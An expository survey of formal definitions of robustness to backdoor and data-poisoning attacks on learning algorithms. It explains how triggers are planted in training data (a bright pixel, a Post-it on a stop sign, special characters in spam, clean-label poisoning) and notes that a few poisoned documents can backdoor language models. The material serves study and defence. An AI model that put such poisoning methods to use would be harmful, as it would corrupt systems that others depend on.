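# Formal definitions of robustness to backdoor attacks on learning algorithms

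## Learning from examples, and the two moments at which it can be attacked

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning system has two stages. First, an adversary changes some of the data the system learns from. Later, when the system is in use, the adversary changes an input so that the system gives a wrong answer. The first change prepares for the second. Typically, the adversary puts a mark, called a trigger, on some of the training examples, and the trained system then misjudges new inputs that carry the same mark. A learning algorithm is robust to such attacks if its predictions stay correct despite both changes. Researchers have defined this robustness formally in several ways, and a theorem that holds under one definition can fail under another.

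### Learning as a mathematical problem

Spam filtering is a common first example of machine learning. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, starts with a naive program that memorizes every email its user has labelled as spam. The program cannot judge new messages, which are the ones a filter needs to classify. Learning theory studies how well a program can do on inputs it has not seen before.

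In the spam example an input x is a message, and its label is "spam" or "not spam". The true labelling function f assigns each message its correct label. Messages arrive at random from a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. A training set S consists of m messages, drawn independently from D, together with their labels. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, and a learner L is an algorithm that maps a training set to a classifier, written L(S). The label that this classifier gives to a message x is therefore L(S)(x). The risk of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

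risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A learner usually chooses its classifier from a fixed collection, the hypothesis class H. Thresholds on a line are the simplest useful case. Suppose the filter looks at one number x per message, say the share of capital letters, and a message is spam when this number is above some unknown cut-off a*. H then contains all rules of the form "spam if x is greater than a", and learning means choosing a. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses a member of H that makes the fewest mistakes on S. Here, any cut-off between the highest number labeled "not spam" and the lowest labeled "spam" makes no mistakes.

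The example is realizable, which means that some member of H has zero risk. In the agnostic setting, H may contain no such rule, for instance because a few honest people write in capitals. The learner then aims for a risk close to the lowest that any member of H achieves.

A class H is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner L meets any target of accuracy and confidence once it has enough examples. That is, for every ε and δ there is a sample size m at which the risk of L(S) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S. The same m must work for every distribution D and every true rule in H. For thresholds, we can mark off a stretch just below a* and another just above it, each holding a fraction ε of all messages. If at least one training message lands in each stretch, every cut-off that fits S lies within the two stretches and has risk at most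 ε. All m messages miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that either stretch stays empty is at most 2e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/ε. For a risk of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, 369 examples are enough.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can receive either label, but with two points no threshold rule can label the left one spam and the right one not spam. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against inferring the dimension from the number of adjustable parameters, since the rules given by the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

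The central theorem, due to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, is that a class of two-label classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The same is true in the agnostic setting. Zhao explains that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable because it can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so the labels of the points already seen give no information about the rest.

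All of this assumes that the training set is a genuine sample from D, and that the inputs on which people later use the classifier also come from D. An adversary can break either assumption, or both.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack happens after training. The filter has learned from honest data, and a spammer rewords a message, perhaps swapping a letter for a digit, until the filter lets it through. The test perturbation set B_r(x) contains all inputs the adversary may submit in place of x, usually those within distance r of x. For email, it might contain every message that differs from x in at most r characters. The attack succeeds if some x' in B_r(x) receives a label other than f(x). A classifier is evasion robust at x if no such x' exists.

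A poisoning attack happens before or during training. The adversary replaces S with another training set S', and the learner returns L(S') instead of L(S). The adversary's budget b is the number of examples it may tamper with, for instance by deleting or inserting them. As a fraction of m, the budget is η = b/m. The training perturbation set A_b(S) contains all the training sets that the adversary can produce from S with budget b. The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) count a poisoning attack as successful if the poisoned model is significantly less accurate than the clean one. Other poisoning attacks have narrower aims. For example, a company could report a rival's newsletters as spam so that the filter blocks those and little else.

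Manoj (2025) uses a spam filter to explain the backdoor attack in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, in a chapter based on joint work with Avrim Blum. The adversary takes typical spam messages, inserts a small mark that readers will not notice, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, and adds the messages to the training set with the label "not spam". The learner learns to associate the mark with that label. The adversary can then get almost any spam message past the filter by adding the mark, while the filter treats unmarked mail as it would have without the attack. The mark does not change a message's correct label, so a marked advertisement for fake watches is still spam.

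The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. A dishonest supplier can also install a backdoor by rewriting the training code or editing the finished model. The learning-theory definitions considered here leave the learner L intact and let the adversary change only its data.

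### The first backdoored networks

The first papers on backdoors in neural networks appeared in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on examples the customer has held back. A malicious firm therefore wants the network to pass that test but err whenever the trigger is present.

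Their first experiment used a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They added marked copies of training images with false labels and retrained the network. In one version of the attack, the false label was the next digit up. The backdoored network misread 0.48 percent of ordinary images, compared with 0.50 percent for a network without the backdoor, and gave more than 99 percent of marked images the false label. A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network's average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network without the backdoor, and it labelled 90.3 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign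 near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

The adversary in these experiments was powerful. The firm ran the whole training procedure, and in some of the digit attacks the researchers had to adjust its settings to make training converge. Marked copies making up 10 percent of the training data were enough for the digit attack, but that is still a lot for an outsider to plant.

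Four months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) removed most of those advantages in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their adversary knew neither the model nor the existing training data and could only insert examples. Against a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, inserting about 50 images (b = 50 and η below 0.01 percent in the notation above) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Five insertions were enough when the adversary wanted only inputs resembling one particular image to be accepted. The trigger could also be a physical object. When different people put on a particular pair of reading glasses, the system recognized them as the person the adversary had chosen.

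Both papers report two numbers, which have since become the usual way to describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the adversary wants. Manoj makes the second number precise by counting only inputs whose true label differs from the adversary's target label t. If patch(x) is the input x with the trigger added, the attack success rate is

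Pr[L(S')(patch(x)) = t], with x drawn from D among inputs with f(x) ≠ t.

Without this restriction, a filter with no backdoor would seem partly compromised, because it correctly passes legitimate mail with or without the mark.

A high error rate on triggered inputs also needs a baseline, since a sticker can cause errors even in a network trained on clean data by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this baseline in a variant of the attack that aimed at any wrong label. The yellow square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4 percent on clean signs to 1.3 percent on marked ones, so the poisoning caused nearly all of that drop.

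### Why clean test data cannot reveal a backdoor

Suppose that a fraction p of ordinary messages carry the trigger. Two filters that agree on every message without the trigger can differ in risk by at most p, even if one of them is wrong on every message with it. A larger test set does not help much. If one ordinary message in a million contains the special character, a test on 10,000 messages has about a 99 percent chance of including none that do. In the digit experiment p was zero, because the corner pixel was always dark in the original images. The PAC guarantee does not exclude a backdoor either, since a classifier with risk below ε can still be wrong on every input with the trigger, as long as those inputs make up less than ε of D.

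The argument assumes that poisoning does not change the classifier's behaviour on unmarked inputs, which is only roughly true in practice. Gu and colleagues found that error on clean digits rose as the share of marked training images grew. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the traffic-sign network's average clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A customer would have noticed this drop by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but the customer in their scenario has only a target for overall accuracy, which a clumsy attack can meet. A test on clean data will therefore sometimes expose a poorly made backdoor, but a good score is not evidence that the network has no backdoor.

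Testing a model on inputs the tester chooses is stronger, but it can still fail. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues show how to alter a finished model so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester limited to queries can distinguish it from the original. Their adversary edits the model directly, rather than only poisoning its training data.

### What a definition has to settle

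If testing cannot rule out a backdoor, the remaining option is to prove that the learner resists one, which requires an exact definition of the adversary. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues define a threat by the adversary's capabilities and goal. For backdoors, the capabilities have three parts, so a definition must specify four things in total.

A_b(S) contains the allowed training changes, so defining it requires specifying both the budget, such as 50, and what the adversary may do with it. In the face-recognition attack, the adversary inserted new images with labels of its choice. NIST treats control over labels as a separate capability, which the adversary lacks in what NIST calls clean-label poisoning. A spammer without this control could not label marked spam as "not spam" and would need another method.

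B_r(x) is the set of altered versions of the test input x that the definition allows, and this set can easily exclude the attack that prompted the definition. A Post-it note completely changes a small patch of a photograph. If B_r(x) contains only images in which every pixel is within a slight shade of the original, it excludes the stop sign with the note on it, and a proof of robustness over B_r(x) does not cover that attack.

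Adversaries also differ in when they choose the alteration. The spammer with the special character chooses it before training and must use the same one afterwards. A more flexible adversary would examine the trained filter first, then pick the best alteration for each message. Knowledge of the target also matters, because an adversary who knows in advance which message has to get through can devote the entire budget to it, while one who does not must prepare for many.

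The last thing to define is an error. This seems clear when nobody would notice the mark, because the marked message keeps its true label and the filter should still assign that label. But B_r(x) may also contain alterations that turn a fraudulent offer into an innocent note, and then it is unclear whether the correct label is that of the original message or the altered one. Gu and colleagues avoided true labels in their formal statement and required the backdoored network to disagree with an honestly trained one. By that standard, a backdoor that corrected one of the honest network's mistakes would count as a success for the adversary.

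## Which changes to the training set are allowed

The training perturbation set A_b(S) comes from *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021), which defines five versions of it. Each version treats S as a multiset, so repeated examples count separately and order does not matter.

| Adversary | Training sets S' in A_b(S) | Budget b that changes the majority label |
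|---|---|---|
| Deleting, Rem_b | S' is part of S and keeps at least m − b examples | 21 |
| Inserting, Add_b | S' contains all of S and has at most m + b examples | 21 |
| Relabelling, Flip_b | S' is S with at most b labels changed | 11 |
| Replacing, Rep_b | S' has m examples, at least m − b of them from S | 11 |
| Deleting and inserting, AddRem_b | S' keeps at least m − b examples of S and has at most b others | 11 |

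The last column is for a simple learner that ignores the inputs and gives every message the most common label in its training set. Suppose that 60 of 100 training messages have the label A and 40 have the label B, so that L(S) always outputs A. Deleting an A or inserting a B narrows the gap between the labels by one, so 20 such changes produce a tie and the twenty-first makes B the majority. Relabelling an A as a B, or replacing an A with a B, narrows the gap by two, because A loses an example and B gains one. Ten of these changes give 50 of each label, and the eleventh leaves 49 A's and 51 B's. The adversary in the bottom row may make both b deletions and b insertions, so a budget of 11 is again enough.

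### How the five sets relate

Relabelling an example is a special case of replacing it, and replacing an example amounts to deleting it and inserting another, so Flip_b(S) lies inside Rep_b(S), which lies inside AddRem_b(S). AddRem_b(S) also contains Rem_b(S) and Add_b(S). Rep_b(S) consists of the training sets in AddRem_b(S) that still have m examples. Gao and colleagues regard the adversary who replaces examples and the one who adds and removes them as essentially equal in power.

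Because of these inclusions, a theorem about one definition can imply a theorem about another. A learner that withstands every set in AddRem_b(S) also withstands the other four adversaries. In the opposite direction, if an adversary who can only delete examples can defeat every learner, so can one who can both delete and insert them.

Work on certified defences often measures the change from S to S' by their symmetric difference, the number of examples in S but not in S' plus the number in S' but not in S. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses this measure, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes it as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turn one set into the other. A replacement counts as two steps because it removes one example and inserts another.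 A relabelling also counts as two, because it removes the pair (x, A) and inserts the pair (x, B). The attacks on the majority learner therefore take almost the same number of steps, 21 by deletion or insertion and 22 by relabelling or replacement. A guarantee against nine steps covers nine deletions or nine insertions, but only four replacements.

An adversary who can only relabel cannot add the trigger to a training message that lacks it. The majority learner does not show this limit, because it ignores the inputs. The attacks that started the field needed more than relabeling. For example, the face-recognition attack of Chen and colleagues belongs to Add_50(S).

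Relabelling can also be much easier to defend against. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives guarantees for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For at least half of the test images, the prediction provably stays the same under more than 300 label changes, but the guarantee covers only nine insertions or deletions. The two figures come from different versions of the method, and the version for label changes relies on the adversary leaving the inputs unchanged. A claim such as "robust to 300 poisoned examples" therefore means little unless we know which set A_b(S) it refers to.

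Gao and colleagues also let the adversary reorder the examples, which matters for learners that treat the training set as a sequence. One of their constructions cuts the sequence into consecutive blocks and trains a separate classifier on each, so b replacements can alter at most b blocks. An adversary who may also shuffle the sequence can alter every block. They therefore assign each example to a block by hashing its content instead of using its position.

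### Moving every example a little

A count of changed examples is a poor measure of an adversary who alters many inputs very slightly. If every photograph in S becomes one shade lighter, all m examples differ from the originals, and even b = m − 1 is too small a budget. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, measure the distance that the inputs move instead. Each input is a vector of numbers, and d = (d_1, ..., d_m) lists one shift for each training input. They write D + d for the shifted training set. Since D stands for the distribution here, the same set is

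S + d = {(x_1 + d_1, y_1), ..., (x_m + d_m, y_m)}.

The adversary may choose any shifts whose combined size stays below a radius R:

√(‖d_1‖² + ... + ‖d_m‖²) < R,

where ‖d_i‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the shift. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the trigger turns one black pixel white. Each marked image then contributes a shift of length 1, and marking 100 images gives a combined size of √100 = 10. Marking 10,000 images with a pixel one tenth as bright gives 10 as well. The adversary can thus trade the strength of the mark against the number of images that carry it, but has to accept a mark half as strong in order to place it on four times as many.

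Neither kind of set contains the other. The shifts in S + d don't change any labels, so the adversary can't change the majority learner's output, however large the radius R is. But a single replacement can exceed R by adding an image far from anything in S.

Weber and colleagues describe a backdoor attack as a shift of r training inputs together with new labels for those r examples. Their condition on R limits only the shifts. The guarantee compares a classifier trained on the poisoned set with one trained on the set where every shift d_i is zero. In their formula, the second set still has the new labels, so the guarantee rules out any influence of the planted marks but does not cover damage from the false labels alone.

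### Keeping the labels true

Other definitions restrict the labels. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) calls an example (x, y) clean-label if y is the correct label of x, even if the distribution D would hardly ever produce x. A clean-label adversary may use only sets S' in A_b(S) whose examples all satisfy y = f(x).

Under this condition, a relabelling adversary can make no changes, because any new label for a correctly labelled message is false. An inserting adversary can still choose which inputs to add. Against the majority learner, inserting 21 genuine B's works as well as inserting 21 forged ones, and so does replacing 11 A's with genuine B's.

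Deletion is always clean-label, because the labels in S are true to begin with and removing examples adds no false ones. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point this out in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, where the poisoning adversary only removes examples. This restriction makes an impossibility theorem stronger, because the failure cannot be due to false labels, and checking each remaining label would not reveal the attack.

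An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every label in the training set is correct. A spammer who cannot get spam containing the special character labelled "not spam" can instead add the character to honest newsletters, whose correct label is "not spam". If some spam already contains the character, deleting those messages from S has a similar effect. In both cases the character becomes evidence that a message is honest mail.

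Some definitions that require true labels do not limit how many examples the adversary may insert. Hanneke and colleagues cite work by Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao (2021) on such an adversary, who may insert any number of clean-label examples. The condition y = f(x) is stricter than the one in the NIST taxonomy, which requires only that the adversary has no control over the labels. Under the NIST condition, a label can still be false if, for example, an annotator mistakes an advertisement for a personal letter.

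### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists studied adversarial training data long before backdoor attacks. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced the model now called malicious noise. Each training example is independently assigned to the adversary with probability η, and the adversary can choose any input and any label for it. The remaining examples are honest examples from D. The adversary knows D, the true rule f and all earlier examples, but not the later ones.

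Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee a risk of ε unless η is less than ε/(1 + ε), so the adversary can force a risk of η/(1 − η). A simplified version of their proof uses two rules, f_0 and f_1, that disagree about a single message u. Suppose η is 10 percent and u makes up one ninth of all honest mail. Out of 100 training examples, about 90 are honest, and about ten of those are copies of u with the correct label. The adversary uses the other ten examples to submit u with the wrong label. The learner then receives about ten copies of u with each label, and would receive the same data if the other rule were true, so it cannot tell which rule is true, however much data or computing power it has. Whatever label its classifier gives u is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule the risk is one ninth, or about 11 percent.

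The harm here depends much more on the choice of examples than on the error rate. Kearns and Li note that some useful classes have efficient learners that tolerate any error rate η below one half when chance alone flips each label with probability η. They credit this result to Angluin and Laird, who introduced that milder model.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) gave the adversary more freedom. The adversary first looks at all m honest examples, then chooses which ones to remove and replaces them with arbitrary examples. The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with parameters m and η. With m = 1,000 and η = 5 percent, it averages 50 and is rarely far outside the range 35 to 65. Apart from this variation in the number of replacements, the adversary is the same as in Rep_b(S). Gao and colleagues describe their replacing adversary as essentially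 a nasty-noise adversary who also knows the test input.

Bshouty and colleagues showed that nasty noise forces an error of 2η for any non-trivial class. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) summarizes the argument. Suppose u now makes up a share 2η of the honest mail, say 20 copies in 100. The adversary gives ten of them the wrong label, so the two labels again tie and the classifier risks an error of 20 percent. The attack changes only labels, so the bound of 2η also applies to a relabelling adversary. If the VC dimension is finite, empirical risk minimization can get arbitrarily close to 2η with enough examples.

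The factor of two arises for the same reason as the 11 and 21 in the majority example. Blanc, Huang and colleagues explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) that a malicious adversary in effect only adds examples, whereas a nasty adversary removes some first. The two formulas are more alike than they look, because η under malicious noise is a share of the set that the learner receives. If the adversary inserts b examples into m honest ones, that share is b/(m + b), so η/(1 − η) equals b/m. Inserting b examples thus forces an error of b/m, and replacing or relabelling b examples forces 2b/m.

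Apart from this factor, how much the power to remove examples matters depends on whether the learner must work under every distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that an efficient learner for malicious noise that works under every distribution D can be turned into an efficient learner for nasty noise whose error is larger by roughly η. Removing examples has much the same effect as changing D, and such a learner already works under any D. When the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert). Their construction hides a secret key in the labels of certain inputs. A malicious adversary can only add an example that contradicts an honest one, which reveals that this bit of the key has been tampered with, whereas a nasty adversary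 can replace the honest example so that there is no contradiction to detect.

Both forced errors apply only to classifiers that give a fixed answer to each input. A classifier that picks its label for u by a fair coin toss is wrong on u only half the time. Blanc showed that randomized classifiers can halve the error under malicious noise to ½ · η/(1 − η), and that the best possible error under nasty noise is 3η/2, or η if the learner knows D. For a relabelling adversary, the best possible error is also η. Classifiers with fixed answers do nearly as well when no single input is common enough to recur in the training set, so the bounds of η/(1 − η) and 2η depend largely on one message being very frequent.

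These noise models measure the ordinary risk on unaltered inputs, which an adversary who plants a backdoor tries to keep low. The classical bounds do not directly apply to clean-label adversaries because the proof of Kearns and Li depends on wrong labels, as Mahloujifar et al. (2018) observe.

### Fixed numbers and fractions

A budget of 50 examples equals a budget of 1 percent when the training set has 5,000 examples, but the 1 percent budget allows more changes when the set is larger. Theorems about learning usually let the training set size m grow, so the budget b has to be specified as a function of m. Gao and colleagues write it as b(m) for this reason.

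| Budget | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, b = 50 | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.005%) | 50 (0.00005%) |
| Vanishing fraction, b = √m | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) |
| Constant fraction, b = m/100 | 100 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000,000 (1%) |

A fixed limit on the number of poisoned examples suits a spammer who writes each message by hand. If an attacker controls one in every hundred accounts that contribute data, a constant fraction is more suitable, because the number of examples they contribute grows in proportion to the training set size m. Budgets such as √m fall between these two, growing without limit but more slowly than m. The notation b(m) = o(m) covers any budget whose share of the training set shrinks to zero as m grows, including a fixed number.

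More honest data can remedy the attack only if the fraction of examples the adversary controls shrinks as the training set grows. With b = √m, the error of 2b/m that a replacing adversary can force falls towards zero as m grows, whereas with b = m/100 it stays at 2 percent. Gao and colleagues found that the distinction between vanishing and constant fractions also determines what is learnable when the adversary knows the test input. A shrinking fraction does not guarantee safety in practice, though, because a near-constant number of poisoned documents has been enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

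The allowed fraction can also shrink as a quantity other than m grows. The poisoning adversary of Diochnos and colleagues may remove, for instance, a fraction 1/n^10 of the training set, where n is roughly the number of coordinates of an input. For a given n, this fraction is constant and far smaller than the rates in the classical noise bounds. It amounts to less than one example until m reaches n^10, which is ten billion when n is 10.

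## Which changes to the test input are allowed, and what counts as an error

A definition of robustness must specify, for each test input x, the set B_r(x) of allowed altered inputs and the label that the classifier should give each x' in that set. The choice of label matters most when an alteration can change the true label.

### Norm balls

When inputs are vectors of numbers, B_r(x) is usually a norm ball, which contains every x' whose difference δ = x' − x has size at most r. Zhao treats both the norm and the radius as part of the specification. Three measures of size are common:

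- ‖δ‖₀ is the number of coordinates that change.
- ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + ...).
- ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate.

The table shows how they apply to an image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels (784 in total), where each pixel's brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Trigger | ‖δ‖₀ | ‖δ‖₂ | ‖δ‖_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
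| A white square of 6 × 6 pixels on black | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| A faint overlay that changes every pixel by 0.05 | 784 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

An l0 ball of radius 1 contains every one-pixel trigger, however bright, but not the overlay. The overlay does fit in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05, which excludes the white pixel. An l2 ball lets the adversary alter more pixels if each change is smaller. Weber and colleagues tested a one-pixel trigger, a four-pixel trigger and a noise pattern over the whole image, all scaled to an l2 norm of 0.1. On a 784-pixel image, that allows a change of 0.1 to one pixel, 0.05 to each of four, or about 0.0036 to every pixel.

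A faint overlay can have a large effect because many small changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel of a 784-pixel image by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and bases its label on the total. Turning one black pixel white changes the total by 0.1. An overlay could instead brighten the pixels with positive weights by 0.05 and darken the others by the same amount, which would change the total by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9.

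For text, the number of edits can replace the norm. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses an edit distance that counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words). The radius is a fraction of the text's length, so a radius of 0.2 allows ten edits to a text of 50 tokens. This covers misspellings and inserted words or short sentences.

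### Patch functions

A norm ball lets the adversary choose a different alteration for every input, whereas a trigger is a single rule for altering all of them. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call such a rule a patch function. It maps each input x to another input, patch(x), and they classify patch functions by their effect on the true labels. A patch function is fully consistent with the true rule f if

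f(patch(x)) = f(x) for every possible input x.

It is (1 − β)-consistent on the distribution D if this equation holds with probability 1 − β for an x drawn from D. The trigger can be easy to see. A bright purple banner across an advertisement for fake watches is a consistent patch, because the message is still spam.

Their main example is a linear classifier. The true label of x is the sign of ⟨w\*, x⟩, the sum that results from multiplying each coordinate of x by the matching coordinate of a weight vector w\*. The patch adds a fixed vector v to every input, with v orthogonal to w\*, so that ⟨w\*, v⟩ = 0. Then

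⟨w\*, x + v⟩ = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + ⟨w\*, v⟩ = ⟨w\*, x⟩,

and no label changes. If w\* is (1, 0), for instance, only the first coordinate matters, and the patch may add 100 to the second. The patch is fully consistent however long v is, although a norm ball wide enough to contain x + v also contains inputs with the opposite label.

A patch can be 1-consistent without being fully consistent. Suppose the filter gives each message a score x and the true rule is "spam if x is greater than 0". If no real message has a score between −0.5 and 0.5, a patch that subtracts 0.3 from the score never changes the label of a real message. It would change the label of a message with score 0.1, but D never produces one. Manoj and Blum make the same point about linear classifiers with a margin γ, where every real input lies at least γ from the boundary. Any shift shorter than γ is then 1-consistent.

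If scores are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, subtracting 0.5 turns spam with scores up to 0.5 into honest mail. That is a quarter of all messages, so β is 0.25. Manoj and Blum set β to zero in their main results, so the trigger almost never changes a true label.

### Three meanings of error

Take the same true rule, with the cut-off at 0, and a message with score x = 0.3. The adversary may move the score by up to r = 0.5 and submits x' = −0.1. A classifier h that equals the true rule labels x' "not spam". Whether this is an error depends on the label we compare it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three comparisons, each of which gives a different risk:

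- Corrupted-input risk is the probability that some x' in B_r(x) has h(x') ≠ f(x).
- Error-region risk is the probability that some x' in B_r(x) has h(x') ≠ f(x').
- Prediction-change risk is the probability that some x' in B_r(x) has h(x') ≠ h(x).

In all three, x comes from D. h labels the original message x "spam" and the altered message x' "not spam", so its prediction has changed. h commits a corrupted-input error because the original message was spam, but no error in the error-region sense because the altered message is not spam.

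By contrast, a classifier with its cut-off at −0.3 labels every score from −0.2 to 0.8 "spam". This matches the true label of x = 0.3, so the adversary cannot change the prediction or cause a corrupted-input error. But the classifier makes an error-region error at x' = −0.1, whose true label is "not spam".

Corrupted-input risk suits alterations that damage an input without replacing it. If someone smudges a digit on a cheque, the bank wants to know which digit the customer wrote. Error-region risk is more suitable when the altered input has its own meaning. If a spammer rewrites a fraudulent offer until it is an innocent note, a filter that delivers the note has made no error. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, object to corrupted-input definitions because they can count an altered input x' as a successful attack even when the classifier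 is right about x'.

The next table gives the three risks when scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and r is 0.5.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Corrupted-input risk | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, cut-off 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 5% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Always "not spam" | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% |

The true rule has a corrupted-input risk of 50 percent because the adversary can push any score between −0.5 and 0.5 across the boundary. The classifier with cut-off 0.1 misclassifies only scores between 0 and 0.1, but the adversary can move any score between −0.5 and 0.6 into that range, and 55 percent of messages have such scores. Corrupted-input risk is the same for all three classifiers.

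### When the definitions agree

If no change in B_r(x) alters the true label, meaning f(x') = f(x) for every allowed x', then corrupted-input risk equals error-region risk. In the spam example, this happens when every real score is more than 0.5 from the cut-off. Prediction-change risk equals both if the classifier is also correct on every unaltered input.

Researchers often assume that small changes to a photograph do not change its true label. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) finds this more plausible for CIFAR-10 photographs, where boats and dogs look very different, than for handwritten digits, where a 3 can easily become an 8. Gourdeau calls the corrupted-input notion "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region notion "exact-in-the-ball".

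A fully consistent patch makes the assumption true by definition. Since f(patch(x)) equals f(x), a label that is wrong for the original message is also wrong for the marked one. With a (1 − β)-consistent patch, f(patch(x)) and f(x) differ on a fraction β of inputs, so the error rate on marked inputs measured against f(patch(x)) can differ from the rate measured against f(x) by at most β.

### Realizable problems and constant classifiers

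In a realizable problem, where the hypothesis class H contains a perfect classifier such as the true rule, error-region risk can also be zero, because the true rule labels every x' correctly whatever the radius. H therefore still contains a perfect classifier when the adversary is added, although that classifier may be harder to find. The 2019 impossibility proof by Diochnos and colleagues uses error-region risk, so the failure it establishes cannot come from the lack of a good classifier.

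Corrupted-input risk gives no such assurance. With scores spread evenly and r = 0.5, every threshold rule has a corrupted-input risk of at least 50 percent, and more training data cannot lower that minimum. At r = 0.7, the true rule's risk rises to 70 percent, while the risk of a filter that passes everything stays at 50 percent. Gourdeau gives a more extreme example in which inputs are strings of random bits and the true label depends on whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. Flipping one of those bits always changes the label, so the true rule has a corrupted-input risk of 100 percent when the adversary may flip one bit, while a constant classifier has a risk of 50 percent.

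For this reason, "realizable" has two meanings in the literature. Gourdeau uses it to mean that the true rule belongs to H. In work on corrupted-input risk, it usually means that some member of H has zero corrupted-input risk. This second meaning is a much stronger assumption about D when altered inputs can have different true labels.

A constant classifier has a prediction-change risk of zero because it gives every input the same label. It is useless as a spam filter because it either passes all spam or blocks all mail. On the number line, only a constant classifier can keep its prediction unchanged around every input, because any other classifier has a boundary where its label changes. A useful guarantee that the prediction won't change therefore has to apply to particular inputs, and it needs a separate measure of accuracy.

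Work on certified defences often guarantees that a prediction is unchanged without requiring it to be correct. Weber and colleagues require only that planting marks in the training data leaves the predicted label of a marked test input unchanged. If a sticker causes an error even in the classifier trained without those marks, that error does not count against robustness. They measure correctness separately with certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both provably unchanged and correct. He and colleagues compare the attacked model's prediction on x' with a clean model's prediction on x, so a sticker that caused an error in the clean model would count against robustness if it was within the radius. Neither criterion requires the clean model to be correct. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains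 that a guarantee without correctness is still useful, since an applicant for a loan or parole may want proof that nobody forced the decision by tampering with the training data.

Prediction change can also make a classifier look much safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" when every feature on a list is present, on inputs where each feature is present with probability one half. Suppose the true list has two features and the learned list has those two and 18 others. The adversary must change ten features on average to alter the prediction, but never needs more than three changes to reach an input that the learned rule mislabels. It can switch on the two true features and, if all 18 others are present, switch off one of them, so that the true answer is "yes" and the learned rule outputs "no". The standard algorithm Find-S produces overlong lists like this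 for many true rules.

Error-region risk is hard to measure, however. A labelled test set gives f(x) but not f(x') for all the altered inputs, so estimating error-region risk requires knowing more about the true rule. Corrupted-input risk requires only the label of x, and it also makes sense in the agnostic setting, where H may contain no perfect rule. Prediction change requires no true labels. Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers may use the other two as approximations, but they keep error-region risk as the definition of the quantity being approximated.

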